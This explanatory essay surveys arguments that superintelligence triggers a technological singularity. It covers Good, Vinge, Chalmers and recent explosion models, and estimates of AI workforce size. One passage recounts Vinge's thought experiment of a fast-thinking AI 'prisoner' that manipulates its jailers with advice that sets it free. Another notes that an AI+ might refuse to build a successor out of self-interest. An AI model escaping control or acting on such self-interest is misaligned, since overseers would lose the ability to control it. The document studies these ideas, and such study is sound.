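# Superintelligence as the trigger of a technological singularity, and whether AGI must produce it first

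## What AGI, superintelligence and the singularity mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which technology changes too fast for humans to predict or control. In the best-known account, researchers first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. AGI then does the research that produces better AI, leading to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. Superintelligence changes the world faster than people can predict or control.

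Writers set very different thresholds for these terms, which explains part of the disagreement about the singularity. Some would call a machine superintelligent if it clearly outthinks the cleverest living person, while others reserve the term for a machine that outperforms an entire scientific field. These two machines would probably affect the world differently.

### AGI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes unusually concrete thresholds for AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than "human-level" may suggest, since the median human is not a professional physicist, lawyer or programmer. The system can also be much better at some tasks than at others. Current systems already exceed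 people in many respects but lack generality, so Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. That excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain. The system must also beat the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people could achieve. They illustrate this with a hypothetical contest in which tens of thousands of expert-level humans, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, cooperate for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, and would be perhaps ten times faster or more.

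The contest limits people to 2010 technology because they become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, which would otherwise move any threshold based on human performance. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one of their own and giving it the task. The comparison is with a group because one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of the same program working in parallel, and it is unclear whether that would count as an individual or a crowd. If a superintelligence must outperform even groups of people, the distinction is unimportant.

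Both definitions rest on a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are widely separated regions without sharp borders. They do not propose calculating the score for real systems. A system that performed at expert level in every field, and no higher, would be well above their AGI and well below their superintelligence, though they concede that it could arguably be called a form of superintelligence too. This middle region matters because such a system would be an expert in AI research.

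The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an older definition, which many later writers have followed, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he counts social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. The comparison is with the best individual human. Bostrom leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it consists of (he mentions a digital computer, networked computers and cultured brain tissue). In a later essay for Edge, he required a larger margin, with the machine one that "vastly outperforms" the best human brains, but he still compared it with individuals.

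Bostrom also considered whether companies or the scientific community already count as superintelligences, and thought they did not. They can do things that no single person can, but in his view they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, use a human collective as the standard that a superintelligence has to beat. A machine could be far better than any living expert in every field, yet produce less physics in a decade than the whole physics profession. It would meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs.

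The difference affects any claim about what triggers a singularity. On Bostrom's definition, superintelligence could arrive while human institutions still led in science, and its arrival need not cause a singularity. On the DeepMind definition, human institutions have already lost that lead when superintelligence arrives. A singularity is then more natural to expect, but it could also more easily have happened before that point.

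### From von Neumann to Vinge

The idea that accelerating technology might end in a "singularity" goes back at least to the 1950s and a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. The record of it is a single sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

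Later writers, including Vernor Vinge (1993) in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, usually credit the word to von Neumann. But Ulam described only what the conversation was about, so it is unclear from his sentence which of the two men chose the word. Both would have known its technical meaning. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If they had this in mind, they were picturing unpredictable behaviour rather than unbounded growth. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in connection with the remark.

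The idea of an explosion driven by machines came from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that once a machine was "good enough", people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. People would then leave all the problems of science and technology to machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which developed the idea and made it famous, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant that it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which also uses the individual human as the standard. Good called the runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable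 than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that guess has held up better than his predicted date.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, connected Ulam's term "singularity" with Good's ultraintelligent machine. He had used the term in a 1983 article for *Omni* magazine, but it spread through his 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In the paper, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been imagining normal progress, whereas he saw the creation of superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity. Without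 it, he thought, the world would only get more new technology than it ever properly absorbed.

His threshold was in one respect lower than Good's, because he wrote of "greater than human intelligence" without saying how much greater. He also thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, more intelligent ones would follow shortly afterwards. A precise boundary between AGI and those later machines would therefore have mattered less to him than to writers who expect the step to take years.

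### Three senses of "singularity"

By the 2000s, "singularity" covered several distinct theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advanced AI research organisation he helped to found. The schools' chief representatives are Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Good. In each school, Yudkowsky separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

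Vinge's singularity is a point past which prediction fails. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and a world in which greater minds produce it would differ in kind from anything humans have experienced. The strong form of the thesis holds that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at its level. The example gives the strong claim only limited support, because a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence that it will win. Someone who cannot predict what a superior mind will do can therefore still know where its actions will lead, at least if they know what it is trying to achieve.

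For Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, the singularity is the steep part of an accelerating trend. He argues that technological change is exponential because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, and that people underestimate future change because they expect it to continue at its past pace. He thinks the exponential rate is itself rising. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he made the estimate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that two trends were reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable. One was the capacity of information technology, and the other was the rate at which engineers replace one fundamental technical approach with another. Growth would look vertical, he wrote, before the middle of the century.

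The curve would only look vertical. Kurzweil states that the growth rates remain finite, and that the rupture exists from the perspective of biological humans who have not enhanced themselves. This qualification is needed because an exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval, so where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. In a 2006 article for The Futurist, *Reinventing humanity*, he accordingly described the singularity as a future period of very fast change, during which people would combine their brain power with their technology. He has put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. His account includes superhuman machines, but the curve was rising long before them, and the reader is meant to be able to extrapolate it through their arrival.

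Good's singularity is runaway self-improvement. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence can create a feedback loop. The core claim is that this loop exists and that the feedback is positive. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits.

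Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast that extends the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's strong claim that nobody can forecast what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's school, which expects progress to depart from the historical curve once machines drive it. Evidence for one kind of singularity is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. A smooth record of exponential improvement in chips supports Kurzweil's trend, but does not by itself show whether runaway self-improvement would occur.

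In mathematics, a singularity is a point in finite time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity, as happens under hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with the quantity. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including exponential ones, which have no such point.

Technology executives have recently used "singularity" more loosely than any of these authors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that AI had already passed the "event horizon". In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. Elon Musk claimed the same month that the singularity had arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026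 that it had begun that year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity is in its "foothills".

These statements come from people whose companies sell AI, and they are hard to test because their truth depends on what "singularity" means. In Vinge's sense, a singularity is under way only if greater-than-human intelligence already drives progress, while Kurzweil's sense requires only a steep enough curve. Altman describes a single exponential with no tipping point, which is closest to Kurzweil's sense. A singularity of that kind could be under way without any machine that meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, let alone DeepMind's.

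### The chain and its two questions

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen divided Vinge's account into three steps. First, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans. Those computers then rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far exceed humans. Finally, the result transforms the world beyond recognition. Splitting the second step into the work of improvement and its product gives four steps: AGI, AI research by AGI, superintelligence, and singularity.

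Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI contributes to the development of better AI, which then contributes more. A laboratory whose AI systems design, code and test their successors would qualify, even if no program rewrites itself. If the process makes AI progress accelerate dramatically, the result is an intelligence explosion. This is an event within AI development, so it takes a further argument to show that it would lead to a singularity, which is an event in the world at large. AI might improve very quickly inside data centres while medical trials, construction and legislation continued at roughly their present pace.

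It is unclear which link, if any, is the trigger. Vinge thought it was superhuman intelligence, and many later authors agree. But AGI might be enough without further improvement, if it were cheap and plentiful. Genewein and colleagues argue that even the abilities of present-day AI could industrialise much cognitive work once their cost fell far enough, and that a series of transformative changes may be a more apt picture than one great step when AGI arrives. The research loop might also be the trigger, with superintelligence as one of its early products.

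The other question is whether superintelligence has to come from AGI. Good's two statements differ on this. In the 1959 statement, the process starts with a machine that is good enough at designing machines, which might be much less than an AGI. In the 1965 statement, it starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything, and how people would build that machine is a separate problem. Vinge listed four means of reaching superhuman intelligence, including computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than pure AI.

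Any system that outperforms huge teams of experts at virtually everything also matches the median human at most things, so a superintelligence is by definition also an AGI. The definitions leave open whether a separate system at roughly human level has to exist first, and whether its research has to produce the superintelligence.

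## Why superintelligence is said to be the trigger

There are two arguments for calling superintelligence the trigger, one about engineering and one about forecasting. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at building machines, so it could start a series of ever better ones. Vinge argued that people cannot foresee a world run by minds greater than theirs. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where it might fail.

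### Good's argument from machine design

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

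The premises show only that the machine is a better designer than a person. An explosion also requires the machine to design something better than itself, and Chalmers argues that it can. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. A better designer can exceed that limit, so the machine can build one more intelligent than itself. The process must then repeat. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds this idea implicit in Good: the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

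Chalmers's step has a weak point, because Good compares the machine with "any man", but advanced AI systems are designed by large organisations. A machine could be more intelligent than each of the thousand engineers who built it and still be a worse designer than all of them working together. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap, but this requires further assumptions about cost and how well the copies cooperate. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence avoids the problem by requiring the machine to outperform large, well-coordinated groups, which sets the starting point of the explosion much higher.

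### Vinge's argument from unpredictability

Vinge called the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence the "precise cause" of the coming change. He gave two reasons, which require different kinds of machine.

One reason is speed. Animals can adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each possibility in the real world. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations much faster still, which would make them as radically different from humans as humans are from other animals. He expected these machines to speed up progress in general, including the creation of still more intelligent entities.

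Vinge's other reason is that forecasting would fail. A forecaster can roughly follow the reasoning of human inventors, but not that of machines that think in ways no person can. He described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As a sign of its approach, he reported that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". This is weak evidence, since it shows what some writers found hard to imagine long before any such machine existed.

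The argument from forecasting does not apply to machines that are only as intelligent as people. Humans already live among billions of minds roughly equal to their own. They cannot predict exactly what other people will invent, but they can usually understand an invention once it exists, check it and regulate it. A large population of AGIs might produce too much for humans to check, but humans could in principle understand anything the AGIs produced.

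Unlike the argument from forecasting, Vinge's argument from speed could apply to AGI. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than a faster clock. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. The argument from forecasting depends on strong superhumanity, because only that produces thoughts people could not have had themselves. The argument from speed needs only the weak kind, which an AGI on fast enough hardware would have.

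Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity, meaning a mind faster than a human's but no deeper, could defeat human control. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers and can communicate with them. Over years of its own time, it could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. At that speed, ten years of the prisoner's thought would take about five minutes of the jailers' time. If the example is sound, people could lose control of technological change to minds no deeper than their own. Vinge would still have called such minds superhuman, so he can keep his claim that superintelligence triggers the singularity, but only if a fast enough AGI counts as a superintelligence.

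### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers used three terms. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and objected, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three. The published paper does define them, though there is no scale for measuring how much more intelligent a human is than a mouse.

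The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be superintelligence. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", circumstances that prevent intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

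Chalmers supported the first premise with two arguments. First, if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

He supported the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers who reach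 human level that way can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers thought that the method behind the first AI would either be extendible or help people to find one that was. An opponent might argue that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that people happen to be able to create intelligence up to exactly their own level and no higher, but Chalmers thought neither very plausible.

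The second premise can hold even if the AI does no research, because human engineers can extend the method they used to create it, much as they improve other software. In this version of the argument, AGI comes before greater-than-human AI but need not be what creates it.

The third premise contains the intelligence explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be human. One step is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If so, AI₁ can create AI₂, a full step above AI₁, and AI₂ can create AI₃. The series continues by mathematical induction, and enough steps lead to superintelligence.

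A numerical example shows how much depends on the thesis. Suppose that superintelligence requires a hundred times the intelligence of AI₀, and that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. The series then reaches superintelligence in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, a pattern Chalmers gives as a way the thesis could fail, the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, as Good's argument requires, but only the first case produces an explosion.

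Chalmers defended proportionality by pointing out that small differences in design ability can have large effects. He suggested that Alan Turing's advantage over an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The example shows that one advantage in ability can matter enormously, but the thesis requires the advantage to recur in every generation, on problems that may be getting harder. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) rejects the argument's growth assumptions as scientifically implausible.

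Chalmers also listed obstacles outside the design process. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war that ends technological progress, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build such systems or might prevent others from building them, and an AI+ might not want to create a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it realised a successor would be against its interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such systems, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

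Because of these defeaters, any machine could be a trigger only in a limited sense. On Chalmers's account, the arrival of AI+ creates the capacity for an explosion, but the explosion begins only if people or machines use that capacity.

He also restated the argument without relying on general intelligence. It needs only a self-amplifying capacity, where systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability is one candidate. Other abilities would then increase to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, or with the ability to build systems that have them. If the correlation were weak, programming ability could explode without much improvement in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, and might not lead to a singularity.

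### Where the runaway process starts

Good's process begins with a machine far more intelligent than any human. Chalmers's account requires only a machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, well short of his definition of superintelligence. In both accounts, as in Vinge's, the machine that starts the process is already above human level.

Other models start with human-level AI rather than superintelligence. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the work. The first doubling takes two years and makes the AIs twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The AIs need to become faster, but not better at thinking. The total time approaches four years, when the model reaches a mathematical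 singularity, though physical limits would stop the real process earlier.

Ord describes a similar starting point in recent economic models of AI research, including one by Davidson and colleagues. These models begin with AI that can do research and development as well as a human, and software efficiency grows from there. Suppose a data centre can run 10,000 artificial researchers. If they halve the computing power each copy needs, the same data centre can run 20,000, and the larger workforce can look for further efficiency gains. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly those gains become harder to find. Every copy could remain as intelligent as an ordinary human researcher throughout.

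Ord therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats the models as something of a lower bound, because the artificial researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably combines both kinds of improvement.

An AI that matches human AI researchers is a different starting point from AGI. The median human cannot do AI research, so a system could match the median human on most tasks and still be unable to start the process. A system excellent at programming and experiments but poor at many ordinary tasks might start it before anyone had built an AGI. Chalmers allowed that, in principle, even a system far below human level could set off the same series if it could improve itself or design better successors. He cited Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" as a theoretical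 example, but noted that nobody had implemented them and that it was not obvious such systems would exist in practice.

### Onset, outcome and effect

Anyone who claims both that superintelligence starts the intelligence explosion and that the explosion produces superintelligence risks arguing in a circle. The claims are compatible only if they refer to different events. The *onset* is the point when AI's contribution to its own development makes progress self-amplifying. The *outcome* is the level of intelligence the process reaches. The *effect* is the change in the wider world, which may or may not amount to a singularity.

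In Good's passage, the ultraintelligent machine is the onset of the explosion, machines that leave human intelligence far behind are the outcome, and the end of the need for human inventors is part of the effect. This account is not circular, because the machine at the onset is less capable than its distant successors. But the explosion cannot produce the first ultraintelligent machine, because it starts with that machine. People have to build the first one in some other way, or a weaker process has to produce it.

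Vinge distinguished the events less clearly. He wrote that superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, but later in the same paper he said the essence was the "intellectual runaway". The difference hardly matters if superhuman minds begin the runaway, since the two can then arrive together. But if AI that only matches human researchers can begin it, the runaway comes first and produces superhuman minds.

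Chalmers avoids the ambiguity in *The Singularity: A Reply* by defining a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one. Under this definition, superintelligence is the end point of the singularity, so it cannot be the trigger. The definition leaves out the effect on human history, which Thorstad includes. Following earlier authors, he breaks the singularity hypothesis down into a quantity, a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

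The claim that superintelligence is the trigger can mean two things. One, which is Good's claim, is that the first machine to surpass humans starts the intelligence explosion. This is false if AI that only matches human researchers can start the explosion first. The other is that superintelligence, however it arises, causes the break in history. This could be true even if the explosion began at or below human level. It would be false if cheap and plentiful AGI changed the world beyond prediction or control before any superintelligence existed, or if superintelligence arrived and the world stayed manageable.

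### A threshold that is not a level of intelligence

These accounts disagree about how capable the machine that starts the process has to be. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences argues that the onset need not occur at any particular level of capability. In his model, it depends on whether the gain in research productivity from an improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of further research. He expresses this as a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for the spread of an infection:

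R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment, and so benefits the next system. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability advances. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

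Suppose that a small improvement uses up some of the easy ideas, which makes subsequent research 4% less productive. The improved AI could make research 6% more productive, but half of its contributions fail evaluation or get stuck in human review. The actual gain is therefore 3%, so R is 3/4, or 0.75, and the effect fades. Now suppose that the laboratory improves its review process so that 80% of the potential gain gets through, while the AI itself becomes no more capable. The gain rises to 4.8% and R rises to 1.2, which crosses the threshold, so the effect grows.

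Crossing the threshold may not look dramatic, because the speed of amplification also depends on how long an improvement takes to benefit the next round of research. Burtsev shows that if this delay is fixed, more research activity can speed up the amplification only to a limit. With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the extra progress from an improvement takes at least about 1.9 years to double. A laboratory could therefore be past the threshold for some time before anyone could tell its progress from ordinary acceleration.

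In the basic model, adding money, researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing R, because it brings the gains sooner but also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Rapid progress alone is therefore not evidence of self-amplification.

Burtsev ran the model on a scale where 0 is present capability and 1 is the limit of the current research paradigm. He placed AGI at an illustrative 0.50 and superintelligence at an illustrative 0.80. He describes AGI only as broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and superintelligence as substantially better performance on the same tasks. The table gives his results for different values of a. The ranges in which R exceeds 1 follow from his formula.

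| Scenario | Recursive gain (a) | Capability range with R above 1 | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | none | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | about 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 0 to about 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 0 to about 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

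In the weak scenario, self-amplification starts and ends before AGI arrives, yet superintelligence still comes decades earlier than it would without feedback. In the two faster scenarios, R is above 1 from the start. Superintelligence never marks the onset of self-amplification in these runs, partly because Burtsev assumed that half of the potential gain already gets through at present capability. If he had assumed a much lower fraction today that rose steeply near or beyond AGI, the onset would have come later.

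In the model, self-amplification can also occur without any single machine or laboratory that could count as the trigger. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, too low to sustain the process alone. If each also benefits from the other's improvements, with a transfer of 0.4 in both directions, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Publishing, copied methods and shared tools could therefore take an industry past the threshold even if no company in it would pass the threshold alone.

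Several assumptions limit what the model can show. It treats research capability as a single quantity, the falling cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. It also analyses small changes around an existing path of progress, so an R above 1 does not imply unlimited growth. In the runs above, the limit of the research paradigm is fixed, so research eventually becomes hard enough to bring R back below 1, although a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another episode. The basic runs also assume that power supplies and data centres can expand as fast as the software requires.

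The level of intelligence still matters under Burtsev's threshold. A machine that far surpassed human researchers would probably have a high recursive gain, and it might need less human review, so more of that gain would take effect. Both would raise R, which gives Good's argument some support. But R could still be below 1 if research became difficult fast enough, a possibility not covered by Good's two premises. Under this model, settling the dispute about onset would require measuring the recursive gain, the path of operational closure and the hardening rate. No direct empirical estimates of these exist, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour.

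## How far superintelligence lies beyond human level

Burtsev's positions for AGI and superintelligence were only illustrative, and nobody has measured the distance between them. It may be small, because an AGI would have the ordinary advantages of a computer program from the start, and its developer could run very many copies. If those copies could together outperform any human organisation, superintelligence would arrive almost as soon as AGI did. Otherwise, someone would still have to make the individual systems more intelligent.

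### The advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Three concern how a single system thinks. It can take in and produce information very quickly, and today's language models already read several books in seconds. More computing power speeds up its thinking, either by running each chain of reasoning faster or by running more chains side by side. Its memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have memorised large parts of the internet.

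The other three exist because the system is software. Its operators can move it to a better computer, in some cases while it is running. They can copy it without loss, including everything it has learned since training. A hospital that needs another surgeon must wait years for someone to train, but a company with one well-trained AI specialist could start a thousand more the same day and halt them when demand fell. Copies can also share experience. If they have the same design, they can pool the changes that learning makes to their neural networks, so that each copy learns from what all the others have done.

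All six advantages grow with computing power. People also benefit from faster computers, but much less, so better hardware would widen the gap even if the AI's design stayed the same.

Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analog computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people think well partly because they communicate slowly. Someone who can pass on only a few words a second has to compress what they know into concepts and build detailed models of other minds. A machine that exchanges data quickly has less need to do this and might never learn how. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems many human concepts indirectly, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

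A machine that reasoned like a median person but had read everything, forgot nothing and worked without rest would be more capable than any median person. It would still fall far short of outperforming a whole scientific field, which the DeepMind definition of superintelligence requires. The machine's ability to be copied is the advantage most likely to close that gap.

### How many copies one developer could run

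In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that the AI systems work at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's.

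The calculation is a single division. Language models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of roughly three-quarters of a word, and OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat that as the equivalent of one researcher's working day:

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

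The result is 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens per working day could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

The figure for tokens per working day is the weakest part of this calculation. It is based on how much text existing models produced on the benchmark, but a system as good as a top researcher might need to think for much longer, producing more text. The calculation also gives only the total work done per day, which could come from twenty million copies working at human speed or one million working twenty times as fast.

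Chan and colleagues took their method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Epoch AI started from about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted them into workers in two ways. The first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. The second used software tasks, on which GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. This implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

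An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, gives only about 100,000 workers. That is still about ten times the total staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000. But Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do, and running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do.

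The count would also rise quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which the researchers round down to 10. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper each year. The table applies both rates to the central estimate of 20 million. It assumes the developer keeps its share of the world's computing power and uses all the growth to run more copies of the same system.

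| Years from now | Workforce at tenfold growth | Workforce at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 1 | 200 million | 80 million |
| 2 | 2 billion | 320 million |
| 3 | 20 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 5 | 2 trillion | 20 billion |

At the faster rate, one company's AI workforce would outnumber humanity within three years. The real count could be much lower, because more capable systems may need far more computation and developers will use part of the new capacity for training and experiments. If the first expert-level system needed 1,000 times as much computation to run as today's, the workforce would start at 20,000 and take three years of tenfold annual growth to reach 20 million.

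Suppose the human side in DeepMind's ten-year contest consists of 50,000 experts who each work 250 days a year. Over the ten years they put in 125 million days of work, which 20 million AGI copies would match in just over six days. Measured by labour alone, the copies would win easily if each were as good as an expert. Copies of an AGI at the level of the median human would not meet that condition, because the median human is not an expert researcher.

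### Whether a crowd of copies would be a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues argue that enough copies of a human-level AI could together be superintelligent. They imagine millions or billions of these systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that such a collective would fall short of superintelligence. Human institutions already solve problems too broad for any one member, and a collective of AGIs could do the same by giving each system a part small enough for it to handle.

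AGIs might also be easier to organise than people. A human chief executive can talk to only a few employees a day, so large companies need layers of managers who pass on summaries. An AGI chief executive could in effect talk to everyone. Alternatively, AGIs could trade with one another, using prices to direct effort where it was most useful, with nobody in overall charge. Genewein and colleagues think a collective could keep improving even if its members did not. Training on human concepts might leave AI systems unable to form new ones, which could hold each system near human level, but more copies, faster copies and better organisation could still take the group far beyond it.

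However, a second research team does not necessarily double discoveries the way a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, because a team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) concludes that additional researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

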